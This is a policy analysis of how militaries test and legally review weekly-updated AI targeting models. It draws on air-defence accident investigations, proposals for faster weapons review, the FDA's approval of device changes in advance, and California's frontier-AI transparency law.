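If a model's previous version worked well, it seems wasteful to ignore that evidence when testing an update. Zhao and colleagues give a method for using it cautiously. Before the road tests, the assessor states how confident they are that the system meets a strict target. The calculation then uses the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement. In Kalra and Paddock's example, the 275 million miles required fall to 69 million if the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the car is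 100 times safer than human drivers, but rise to 476 million if the assessor is only 10 per cent confident.

The same formula gives the number of trials a drone would need to complete without a mistake to rule out a mistake rate above 1 per cent. An assessor who was already 90 per cent confident that the rate was below 0.01 per cent would need 76 such trials, and one who was 10 per cent confident would need 517. The standard formula gives 299, though it defines confidence differently.

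Zhao and colleagues suggest that this early confidence could come from simple safety systems that engineers can check without relying on machine learning. A drone might have a timer that ends its search or a boundary it cannot cross. These limit where it can do harm but do not help it tell a tractor from a gun.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much earlier evidence is worth when the conditions change but the software does not. In its example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer driving, which assessors are 90 per cent sure is no more dangerous. A record of 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replaces about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is as safe.

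Even that modest saving may be too much to expect for a weapon. An army retrains its model because the enemy has made conditions harder, so assessors have little reason to be 90 per cent sure that the new conditions are no worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that every new software version of a self-driving car needs some road testing, even if past versions have steadily improved. For the drone, 76 trials would take two days at a test range and fit easily into a weekly update cycle, but someone would first have to justify being 90 per cent confident in a model that nobody had yet flown.

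## Accident investigations: what approved systems got wrong

In three failures of American air defence systems, in 1991, 2003 and 2024, people had noticed the fault or signs of it before the accident, but did not correct it in time or did not tell the crews who needed to know. More testing or a stricter review would have helped only if someone had acted on the results. All three systems ran mostly conventional software, in which engineers write the rules, so these cases are only indirect evidence about trained targeting models.

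### Dhahran, 1991: a correction that arrived a day late

The Patriot is the U.S. Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Engineers designed it to fight Soviet aircraft in Europe and expected a battery to run for a few hours before it moved. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew more than twice as fast as those aircraft, and left batteries running in one place for days.

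GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the congressional watchdog, traces the failure to a timing error. The computer counted tenths of a second from when it was switched on. To predict where a Scud would appear next, it converted that count into seconds, but it had room for only 24 binary digits and lost a tiny fraction. The error grew the longer the computer ran, so the radar looked for the missile further and further from its real position.

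| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Radar's search area off by (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After running for about 20 hours, the Patriot system could no longer track a Scud. The Army received the first sign of this on 11 February 1991, in Israeli data that showed a large shift in the radar's tracking after eight hours. Israeli commanders had attached recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders had avoided doing for fear that the recorders might shut the system down.

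The Army released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could affect targeting, but didn't say how long was too long. On 25 February a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours when it failed to track a Scud. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day. According to The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), Army documents show that the software had arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February.

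The Army therefore needed five days to produce the correction and ten to deliver it. Officials blamed wartime transport for the delay, and GAO does not mention any wait for approval. A faster review probably would not have prevented any of the 28 deaths, but a way to send software over a network, like the one STARK has developed for its drones, might have prevented them all.

Crews could also have corrected the error without new software by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. The Israeli data showed a 20 per cent shift after eight hours, and the system failed at 50 per cent, so simple proportion gives a limit of 20 hours. Army officials never did this calculation because they assumed nobody ran a Patriot for that long. A message telling crews to restart every eight hours would probably have protected the barracks while the software was in transit.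 An army waiting for an update to be transported, tested or reviewed can often issue a temporary limit on use in the meantime.

The Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and each installation took a battery out of action for at least one to two hours. GAO reports no accident caused by those six changes, but it was investigating only the failure at Dhahran.

### Friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

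During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003. As the aircraft began its descent, a battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent the aircraft a coded identification request, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and got no reply. The battery's crew believed a missile was coming straight at them and fired.

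Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the battery. No one was hurt. The second aircraft lost was an American F/A-18 from the Navy, which a battery classified as a ballistic missile and destroyed roughly a week after the F-16 incident.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight factors that contributed to the first shootdown. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The investigating board thought the criteria should have been based on the known threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew could not see the wider air picture. They had not loaded the codes for one of the IFF modes that coalition aircraft used. The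 Tornado's own IFF equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about.

The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent little time teaching them to recognise false alarms. The British board found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, estimated the time available at less than ten seconds. If his estimate is right, even a well-trained crew probably could not have checked the computer's classification.

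The training partly reflected the previous war. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports, citing an Army briefing, that operators had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skills for tracking aircraft. After the Scud attacks of 1991, it was natural to worry most about missiles getting through. In 2003 all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas were engaged, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

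But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same airspace as those nine missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. Two shootdowns in that many flights is a rate of about one in 20,000. To rule out a rate that high with 95 per cent confidence, testers would have needed about 61,000 flights without a mistake. No test range could have provided that many, but a few tests can still show that a certain kind of mistake happens.

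*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) found that a series of operational tests had shown the Patriot misclassifying what it tracked. Developers had not fully corrected the problem in later software, and the Army had not covered it in training. They had assumed that operators would compensate, but had never tested that assumption. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted IFF mode had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

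The Army then developed new software to fix the problems of 2003 and tested it with troops. Hawley, whose team took part in the evaluation, wrote that friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent" in the test. The request to release the software barely addressed the problems with operators and training. The testers seem to have found the important faults both times, but the officials responsible for the system gave their findings too little weight.

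### What Ding's comparison adds

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that accidents like these often begin years earlier, when the armed forces decide what software to buy. In a waterfall process, officials set the requirements, a contractor builds the system, and its users try it near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive. Earlier feedback from users would reveal confusing displays and unexpected uses while engineers could still address them.

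Ding compares this explanation with two older theories. One holds that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly, and the other that well-run organisations can prevent them. Ding tests the three explanations on four American cases by process tracing, which means working out what evidence each explanation predicts and looking for it in the history of the case. The sources include declassified documents and interviews with people who built and tested the systems.

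The 2003 Patriot incidents are one of the four cases. In another, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly measured that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitude readings in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had used similar systems in the Vietnam War, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this. According to Jaffe, the Navy discussed the software requirements with the company in one meeting of a few hours.

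In the third case, the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017 after its crew became confused about which station controlled the steering and engines. Ten sailors died. Crews had regularly disabled the navigation system's touch screens to avoid accidental rudder changes, and crews the Navy surveyed after the collision overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

The fourth case went well. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the U.S. Air Force scheduled flights with software that its own programmers had developed by repeatedly trying it out with users. When the number of flights overloaded the software, liaison officers told the programmers what users needed, and the programmers fixed it within 12 hours.

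The Vincennes case supports Ding's argument well, because someone with combat experience had asked for the missing feature long before the accident. The overall comparison is weaker, because three accidents and one success cannot show how often either way of developing software fails. Many waterfall systems may have worked safely for decades. The Kabul software was also less dangerous, since its failure might have forced an aircraft to land in the wrong place. Ding acknowledges that the operation was a single mission and that the study covers only American cases.

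Ding's argument supports frequent updates based on troops' reports for weapons that change every few weeks. But troops may never learn of mistakes about civilians, as with drones in Ukraine, so developers would still need tests designed to find those mistakes.

### The Red Sea, 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also uses Aegis, shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea early on 22 December 2024. Both crew members ejected and survived. A second missile passed just behind another F/A-18. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had identified the first jet as a cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni rebels who were attacking American ships.

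The Gettysburg's IFF system had failed repeatedly during the deployment, but the sailors on duty did not know it was down that night. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the data link between ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening. After the first report of the attack, the carrier group's watch officer took almost five minutes to intervene. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. An official told investigators that joint training had been too short to try another approach when something did not work.

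A Navy officer later told reporters that the fault in how Aegis worked with IFF affected ships "across the board". The Navy spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults after the shootdown. But the public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group, and does not mention software. Someone who read only the summary would think other ships needed more practice and would not know they needed a software correction.

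Investigators often concentrate on the crew. Ding counted more than 70 references to the captain in the official report on the Vincennes, and none to RCA, the company that developed Aegis. Ding suggests this is because military operators usually staff such inquiries and want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. After the Tornado shootdown, American investigators concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures, and officials attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's IFF, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board accepted that the IFF had failed but also criticised the procedures.

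Testers had used the Gettysburg itself to assess its version of Aegis in August and September 2023. The Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), whose staff Hegseth later cut by about half, reported the results in *Aegis Modernization Program*. The office raised concerns about the stability of the display and radar software and expected testing of this family of versions to end by December 2024. In its next annual report, DOT&E still had too little data to judge whether these versions were effective. Three months after the shootdown, tests on another cruiser revealed performance problems in Aegis and in the network that links ships' sensors. By then, DOT&E reported, the expected end of testing had moved to fiscal year 2027.

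The Gettysburg therefore seems to have gone to war with software that testers had not finished assessing. None of these public reports mentions the IFF fault, so finishing the tests earlier might not have prevented the shootdown. Sailors had already seen the system fail, and telling everyone on watch would have been the quickest protection.

### Which check could have caught each fault

The table gives a judgement on each accident, based on the published findings. "Monitoring" means collecting and acting on reports from systems already in use.

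| Accident | Weapons review | Testing | Operator training | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Unlikely | Probably, with realistic stress on the crew | Possibly | Unclear |
| Dhahran, 1991 | Unlikely | Yes, by running the system for days | Yes, if crews knew when to restart | Found the fault two weeks before |
| Tornado, 2003 | Possibly | Found similar errors before the war | Probably | Found IFF failures in exercises |
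| F/A-18, 2003 | Possibly | Possibly, with several radars close together | Possibly | Unclear |
| McCain, 2017 | Does not apply to navigation | Yes, with ordinary crews | Probably | Crews were already avoiding the touch screens |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Unlikely | Possibly, with ships and aircraft together | Probably | Found the failures, but the watch did not know |

Weapons review does poorly here partly because it checks whether a weapon is lawful, and a weapon can fail without breaking the law. A Patriot that misses a Scud does not violate the law of war, and the rules that protect civilians do not cover a force's own pilots, so a lawyer could have correctly found every weapon in the table lawful. But software that mistakes a Tornado for a missile might also mistake an airliner for one. A reviewer would therefore have had good reason to ask for the Patriot's misclassification results, and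 could then have recommended narrower classification criteria or a restriction near friendly air routes.

In both Patriot cases, forces had changed how they used the system more than they had changed its software. In 1991 they ran it for days instead of hours. In 2003 it operated largely automatically, as a defence against heavy missile attacks would require, while thousands of friendly flights passed overhead. A rule that requires a new review only after a modification would not have covered either change. The handbook by Lawand and colleagues recommends a fresh review when new evidence about performance emerges, which is more useful here.

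The soldiers at Dhahran died because a correction arrived late. Haste contributed to the Tornado crew's deaths, since the battery went into action without its communications equipment and its operators had learned to fire early. Hurried joint training also left the Gettysburg poorly prepared. But none of the six accidents began with a rushed update that introduced a new fatal fault. The cases therefore support correcting known faults quickly more than they support the fear that a hurried update will cause an accident. That fear may still be justified for trained models, where a correction can introduce new mistakes.

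Six accidents are too few to show how often each check fails, and much of the evidence is secret. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and the Navy redacted many of its conclusions about the Gettysburg. There is also no count of accidents that review prevented. When Army lawyers withdrew approval of the 6.8-millimetre cartridge, nobody could say how many unlawful injuries this had prevented, if any. For software, the armed forces could estimate roughly what review prevented by keeping the versions that reviewers rejected, running them on recordings from later operations, and counting the friendly or civilian aircraft they would have marked as targets.

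## Proposals for faster review, and a precedent from medical devices

Lawyers and researchers have proposed moving weapons review closer to the front, placing advisers inside the companies that make weapons, and using software to enforce approvals. Several of these would shorten the wait for a decision, but none would remove the need to test a new version. The best working example of approving changes in advance comes from medicine, where the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI devices install some updates without a new application if it has already approved a plan for them. Few devices have such a plan, and unlike weapons, they don't have to work against an enemy.

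The proposals are easier to compare using a hypothetical case in which a company finishes a retrained targeting model for an attack drone every Monday. Testers need six days to run 299 trials. The file then waits seven days at the Army's national review office, where a lawyer takes one day to read it and write an opinion. The decision arrives after 14 days, and by then the company has finished two newer versions.

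| Change to the procedure | Days to a decision | Does it add review capacity? | Does it reduce full reviews? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | No | No |
| Each brigade's lawyer decides | 7 | Yes, if the lawyers have time | No, every brigade does its own |
| The national office reviews the base system and a regional headquarters reviews changes | 7 | Yes | Yes, most become short checks |
| Advisers work inside the company | 13 or 14 | No, it needs more lawyers | No, but fewer versions should fail |
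| Assessment continues after fielding | 14 | No, it adds work | No |
| Software blocks unreviewed versions | 14 | No | No |
| The national office approves a range of changes in advance | 6 | Yes, it frees lawyers' time | Yes |

### Moving the decision closer to the front

Michael Meier argues in Articles of War that the Pentagon must delegate weapons reviews to military lawyers at the tactical and operational level. Soldiers near the front understand their problems best and often find the solutions, and Meier thinks it unrealistic to make them wait for a central office. The lawyers who now conduct formal reviews would help lawyers in the field keep decisions consistent.

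In their article for the Lieber Institute, McKee and Colclough call the Army's central review process a "single point of failure". They suggest that a unit's lawyer could do a preliminary review and send it up the legal chain for final approval as the weapon matures. In peacetime, a brigade's lawyer could draft the review while soldiers were still experimenting with a drone. In combat, lower levels could approve more on their own.

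For the weekly update, this cuts the delay from 14 days to seven, so the decision arrives on the day the next version is ready. The gain comes entirely from removing the queue at the national office, and there is no public data on how long the real queue is.

Suppose ten brigades fly the drone and a lawyer in each one reads the same file. If each lawyer independently has a one in ten chance of missing a serious fault, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one brigade will fly the faulty version. With a single, equally skilled national reviewer, the chance is 10 per cent, but if that reviewer misses the fault, all ten brigades will fly the faulty version. On average, one brigade flies it either way, so ten equally skilled lawyers are no worse than one, and they do better if those who notice the fault warn the others. But the brigade lawyers would probably be less skilled than the national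 reviewer, because a national office can hire someone who understands trained models, whereas an army would struggle to find ten such people.

A brigade's lawyer also works beside the commander who wants the drone, and may find it hard to refuse. Support from the national office might help, but only if the lawyer has time to ask for it.

It is also unclear whether the United States has enough military lawyers for this. Senators ordered a study of the Space Force's future legal needs (Novelly, 2026, *Does Space Force have enough lawyers for tomorrow’s wars?*). Another Senate provision would require an examination of the Pentagon's use of military lawyers in civilian roles (Novelly, 2026, *Pentagon’s use of JAGs in civilian roles would be probed*). Defense Secretary Hegseth has begun a "ruthless" review of military legal offices. Experts told Federal News Network that the review could reduce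 the number of experienced lawyers. It could also free some lawyers for weapons reviews, since Hegseth wants uniformed lawyers to concentrate on areas such as the law of war.

### Splitting the review between the centre and the theatre

McKee and Colclough also suggest that national lawyers could review a base system once and leave the review of modifications to legal staff at the theatre headquarters, which commands forces across a region. These lawyers would check that each modified version still complied with the law of war.

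This looks better than ten separate brigade reviews. One decision covers every unit in the region, and the national office does one full review a year instead of 52, unless the company makes a larger change such as a new warhead. The theatre's lawyers also know whether the front runs through farmland or towns. Two theatres might both be right to reach different answers about the same model.

Standards could slip from one version to the next. If each check allowed a version to make 10% more mistakes than the one before, the mistake rate could be 2.6 times as high after ten approvals. The base review should therefore set a mistake rate at which a version must go back to the national office.

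McKee is the senior lawyer at one such headquarters, U.S. Army Europe and Africa. The proposal therefore comes partly from someone who sees the problem directly but whose office would gain authority if the Army adopted it.

The two lawyers also propose a streamlined national board that could fast-track critical cases, using AI to sort the requests. This would speed up an occasional urgent update by making other requests wait longer, but it would do little if most requests were urgent, as they probably would be in a contest over camouflage.

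### Advisers inside companies

Wood and Hamilton want review to run alongside development instead of coming at the end. They propose that the United States and other NATO militaries place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms to give advice if the company asks for it.

They argue that if review begins only when a product is ready to deploy, procurement officials fall far behind the technology, and the company must rework every version built since any defect was introduced. For example, if reviewers find in week six that the training pictures from week one contained no ambulances, the company may have to retrain and retest five later versions. An adviser who asked about civilian vehicles in week one could have prevented this.

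The gain is much smaller for a version without faults, which still needs six days of tests and waits in the same queue. The adviser might save the reviewing lawyer a day by preparing the file.

An adviser could also see information that a government lawyer cannot. Goussac and Liivoja point out that private developers hold much of the information and expertise that a meaningful review requires. But under this proposal the company decides when to ask for advice, and a company with an embarrassing test result has a strong reason not to. Wood and Hamilton say that the advisers would add no oversight, which should make companies more willing to talk to them but also means that the advisers cannot stop a bad version.

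Keeping advisers independent is harder. An adviser who has spent a year helping engineers meet deadlines may become reluctant to criticise those engineers, and the reviewing lawyer may hesitate to reject a design that a colleague helped to shape. Suppliers already influence governments in other ways. *Did arms firms help shape MoD spending rules* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, reports on documents about how Palantir, BAE Systems and other firms influenced the British defence ministry's procurement rules. Those rules concern spending, not the legality of weapons, but the companies have the same interest in a favourable decision. A defence ministry could reduce the risk by rotating advisers and barring them from signing reviews of products they had worked on.

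The scheme would also require many more lawyers. If 50 drone makers each had one adviser, the armed forces would need 50 more people who understood both the law and the technology.

### Repeated assessment

*Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025), a paper from the Asser Institute in The Hague, proposes treating every legal approval as provisional. Reviewers would keep collecting evidence from a weapon in use, revise their opinion when they learned something new, and impose any new restriction immediately.

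Kwik observes that most rules require a repeat review only when something about the weapon changes, although people can also discover a fault that was there from the start. In a hypothetical case, autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation because the pattern on traditional local clothing confuses the model when seen from a certain angle. Testers had tried typical regional clothing, but not from that angle. Several platoons have similar incidents. Because nobody has modified the drone, most of these rules would not require another review.

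A repeated review might ban the drone from regions where people wear such clothing. But Kwik expects this to take longer than the month in which the deaths occurred, and therefore wants commanders to act as well. Platoons would share reports with each other and with their superiors, who could then notice that the victims were all local civilians. A commander could reasonably respond by no longer using the drone, by flying it only after confirming that no local civilians were in the area, or by using it only in defence. Continuing to fly it wherever nobody wore patterned clothing would be unreasonable, because the commander would still be guessing at the cause.

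This proposal addresses mistakes that tests missed, which a faster decision before use cannot address. The proposal depends on evidence that armies often fail to collect. Kwik notes that assessments after an attack mostly examine whether it achieved its military objective, and that data on civilian harm are often incomplete. Drones that automatically recorded their models' inputs and outputs would provide some of the missing data.

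Weekly updates would make the investigation harder, because the company would have replaced the model about four times by the end of the month. Investigators would have to find out which version flew on each mission and whether the current version has the same fault. Five incidents that would look like a pattern in one model might be spread across several versions, with only one or two for each.

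Kwik acknowledges that continuous monitoring could be a heavy burden for states with few resources, and presents the framework as good practice rather than an existing legal duty. The framework assumes that states act in good faith and have already carried out the tests and reviews the law requires. Otherwise, states could use the label "provisional" as an excuse to field poorly tested models and discover their faults only after civilians are harmed.

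### Weapons that learn in use

If a weapon keeps learning in use, reviewers have to decide which changes its first approval covers. Suppose a drone learns to aim slightly ahead of moving vehicles. It still attacks the same kinds of target, and better aim adds no obvious risk to civilians, so the original approval could reasonably cover the change. If the drone learns that it destroys more tanks by attacking them when they are close to civilians, the risk has changed and a lawyer should review the drone again.

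Later reviews alone are not enough for such a weapon. Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful use, and reviewers might find in week four that the drone had been behaving unlawfully since week two. Each review therefore has to cover what the weapon does now and whatever it could reasonably learn before the next one. Reviewers can judge this only if engineers restrict the learning, for instance by letting the drone adjust its aim but not its list of targets or its minimum distance from civilians.

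The number of weapons is another obstacle. If 200 drones learned separately, an army could soon have 200 different models. Testing each one 299 times would take 59,800 trials, or more than three years on a range that completes 50 a day. The drones could instead record data without learning from it, and engineers could use the data to train one new model for all of them. The army would then be back to ordinary weekly updates, but testers would have only one version to examine.

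### Blocking unreviewed versions

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a technical system that would tie an approval to the exact version lawyers reviewed. An army would register each autonomous weapon together with the state of its model. Software would check the model against the register at set points, and the system could narrow or withdraw the weapon's permission to act if it found an unauthorised change. The commander's limits on area, time and targets would also go onto a chip in the weapon, which would refuse actions outside those limits even without a radio link.

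This would close the gap in the checklists for Ukrainian crews, which do not cover software versions. It would not speed up review, and slow review would do more harm, because the drones would have to keep flying the old model for 14 days even if it missed most of the camouflaged guns. Commanders would soon demand an override, and if any headquarters could use it freely, the block would achieve little. A better arrangement might let a named officer release an unreviewed version for a small area and a few days, with a record of who decided and why.

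The system can confirm that a model is the approved one, but not that the approval was sound. If lawyers approved a model that mistakes tractors for guns, every drone would run it. Blycha and colleagues accept that Article 36 still requires a legal review, and leave judgements of distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer.

The proposed architecture has no results yet. Simulations are still under way, a full analysis of how someone might attack it is unfinished, and its application to lethal autonomous weapons is left for another paper. A drone out of contact would follow its last instructions, so it could keep using a withdrawn model until it reached its mission limits. The simplest part of the idea is refusing to run a file that differs from the approved one, and an army could adopt that without the rest of the architecture.

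### How the FDA approves changes in advance

The FDA normally assesses a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that a maker generally must submit a further application to change a device after approval. In 2022, Congress allowed the agency to accept a predetermined change control plan with the original application. A later change that follows the plan needs no new application if the device remains safe and effective. The FDA gave its advice for AI software in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued final guidance again in August 2025.

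According to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a plan must contain:

- a description of the changes the maker may make
- a protocol for making them, with criteria that each change must meet
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) lists retraining, compatibility with new equipment and slight adaptations of the intended use as acceptable changes. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) stress that the maker must make the changes exactly as planned, and that some changes still require a new application.

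The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider defined in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law does not specify how detailed the definition must be. An army would face the same question. If the definition is too narrow, it excludes most updates, and if it is too broad, reviewers have approved changes they cannot foresee.

Few makers use these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, counted them among 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found plans for 43 devices, or 5.4 per cent, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Another study, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024,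 or 16.7 per cent. These counts are hard to reconcile, since 28 plans in 2024 would leave only 15 for 2023 and 2025 together. The researchers may have used different definitions or different lists of devices.

Dabek and colleagues consider the low figure a possible missed opportunity and suspect that makers face unidentified barriers. Some makers may not need a plan. *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI, notes that makers generally lock their models once they have authorisation. A company that rarely changes its product gains little from permission to change it, but a drone maker that updates its software weekly would gain much more.

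Public records described the permitted changes for 90 per cent of the plans and the protocol for 83 per cent. No state is known to publish anything comparable about updates to its weapons.

### What happened after one update

There are few published results. One of the most detailed concerns Fibresolve, software that examines chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, compared the first version with an update made under a plan. The new version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the software runs the old version instead.

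Both versions processed scans from the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version identified 37 of the 83, compared with 34 for the old one. Of the 217 patients without the disease, the new version correctly cleared 191 and the old one 188. The two versions agreed on 96.7 per cent of patients, which implies that the update corrected eight mistakes and introduced two.

This is a useful model for weapons testing because the developers fixed the pass criteria in advance and compared the update with the version the FDA had originally authorised. Comparing later updates with that same version would prevent small losses from building up unnoticed. But the update's improvement was small enough to be due to chance, and the product's developers wrote the study.

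The plan's margin would be far too wide for a weapon. The developers had to show only that the new version was less than ten percentage points worse than the old one. Suppose a drone's approved model mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for guns. That margin could let through an update that mistakes almost 11 per cent of them. On a road with 2,000 civilian vehicles, false matches would rise from 20 to nearly 220.

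None of this shows whether advance approval makes patients safer. Such evidence is missing for most of these devices, with or without a plan, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. The researchers it quotes add that the FDA also receives reports the public cannot see. But *AEGIS* notes that the agency's adverse-event database cannot capture a gradual decline in performance, because makers do not have to report one.

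### Why a scanner has no enemy

Test data can go out of date faster for weapons than for medical software, because an enemy hides its guns from drones that can recognise them, while lungs do not change their appearance in response to diagnostic software. Medical software does meet new conditions, such as different scanners and patients, but the Fibresolve developers could still test a 2026 update on scans from 2005 to 2018. Pictures of guns from last month may already be useless if the enemy has since covered the guns with nets.

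Medical researchers can also check results more reliably than armies can. Doctors had examined lung tissue from 284 of the 300 patients, so the researchers could be fairly sure who had the disease. At the front, an army often cannot inspect a vehicle after an attack, and it may never learn about a gun that the drone missed.

If the plan covered retraining only against nets and smoke, an enemy who learned this could switch to another disguise and force the next update into full review. A plan for the drone should therefore permit retraining on new pictures of self-propelled guns however the enemy disguises them. Each version would have to pass tests with fresh pictures of the latest disguise and of civilian vehicles that resemble the disguised guns. The plan would not cover new types of target, a new warhead or the removal of an operator's decision. The approval should also expire after a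 set number of updates.

Under such a plan, the weekly update could go to the troops after six days, as soon as it passed its trials. Advance approval would not help if the enemy changed its camouflage faster than testers could collect pictures of it, because the tests would always cover the previous camouflage.

The medical precedent is weaker still for decision-support software built on a language model. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no sign that the FDA had authorised any device based on generative AI. Change plans assume that a device's behaviour is fixed when the agency clears it. The FDA published a discussion paper on this assumption in August, according to *AI Medical Devices Keep Changing After Clearance* (Goryachev, 2026), and reportedly concluded that generative AI does not meet it. The agency suggests that makers could rerun benchmark tests on modified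 devices, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026).

An army that adopted advance approval would also have to set a pass mark before the fighting. For Fibresolve, the developers had to show that the software found more than 30 per cent of patients with the disease and correctly cleared more than 80 per cent of the others. A weapons plan that let updates through without a lawyer would need a similar figure for how many civilian vehicles a model may mistake for guns. At present, reviewers can avoid setting a number by judging one version at a time. Goussac and Liivoja point out that legal review is a procedure for applying existing law and cannot by itself settle what standards should govern military AI.

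## What the weapons record implies for testing AI models before release

AI companies have much the same problem as armies that retrain their drones. They test a new model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, then keep changing it after release while their rivals do the same. Someone who knew the record of weapons review might predict that this testing will become thinner. The prediction rests on four claims:

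- Most states neglect a duty that has no deadline, no requirement to publish and no outside enforcer. More than 170 states must review new weapons, and only about 20 are known to do so.
- Competition raises the price of delay, which gives even conscientious testers a reason to hurry.
- When updates are frequent, the definition of a new version largely decides how many of them anyone tests.
- AI companies work under the same conditions as those states.

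The weapons record gives the prediction limited support. Estimates of the number of reviewing states have stayed near 20 since 2015, so they show that review has been rare throughout that period, not that it declined under pressure. Many of the states that don't review weapons may lack the lawyers and test ranges to do so. A large AI company has plenty of engineers and must run many tests anyway to learn whether a model is good enough to sell. Evidence that AI testing is declining would have to come from the companies' own record.

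### Duties that AI companies already have

No treaty requires anyone to test an AI model before release, so AI models lack even a weakly observed international duty like the one in Article 36. Some state and regional laws go further. California's governor approved the state legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It covers companies that train frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to National Law Review, these companies must publish a transparency report at or before the release of any new or substantially modified frontier model.

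California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* also requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. In their transparency reports, these companies must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if harm is imminent. A state office must begin publishing anonymised annual reports on these incidents by January 2027.

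SB 53 has deadlines and a publication duty, which Article 36 lacks. But it lets the company choose which tests to run and how long to spend on them. A company whose framework allowed two days of testing could comply by testing for two days and reporting that it did.

The law is also aimed at disasters. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the threshold as one event that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or destroys property worth over $1 billion. A model that gave bad medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, would probably not meet that threshold.

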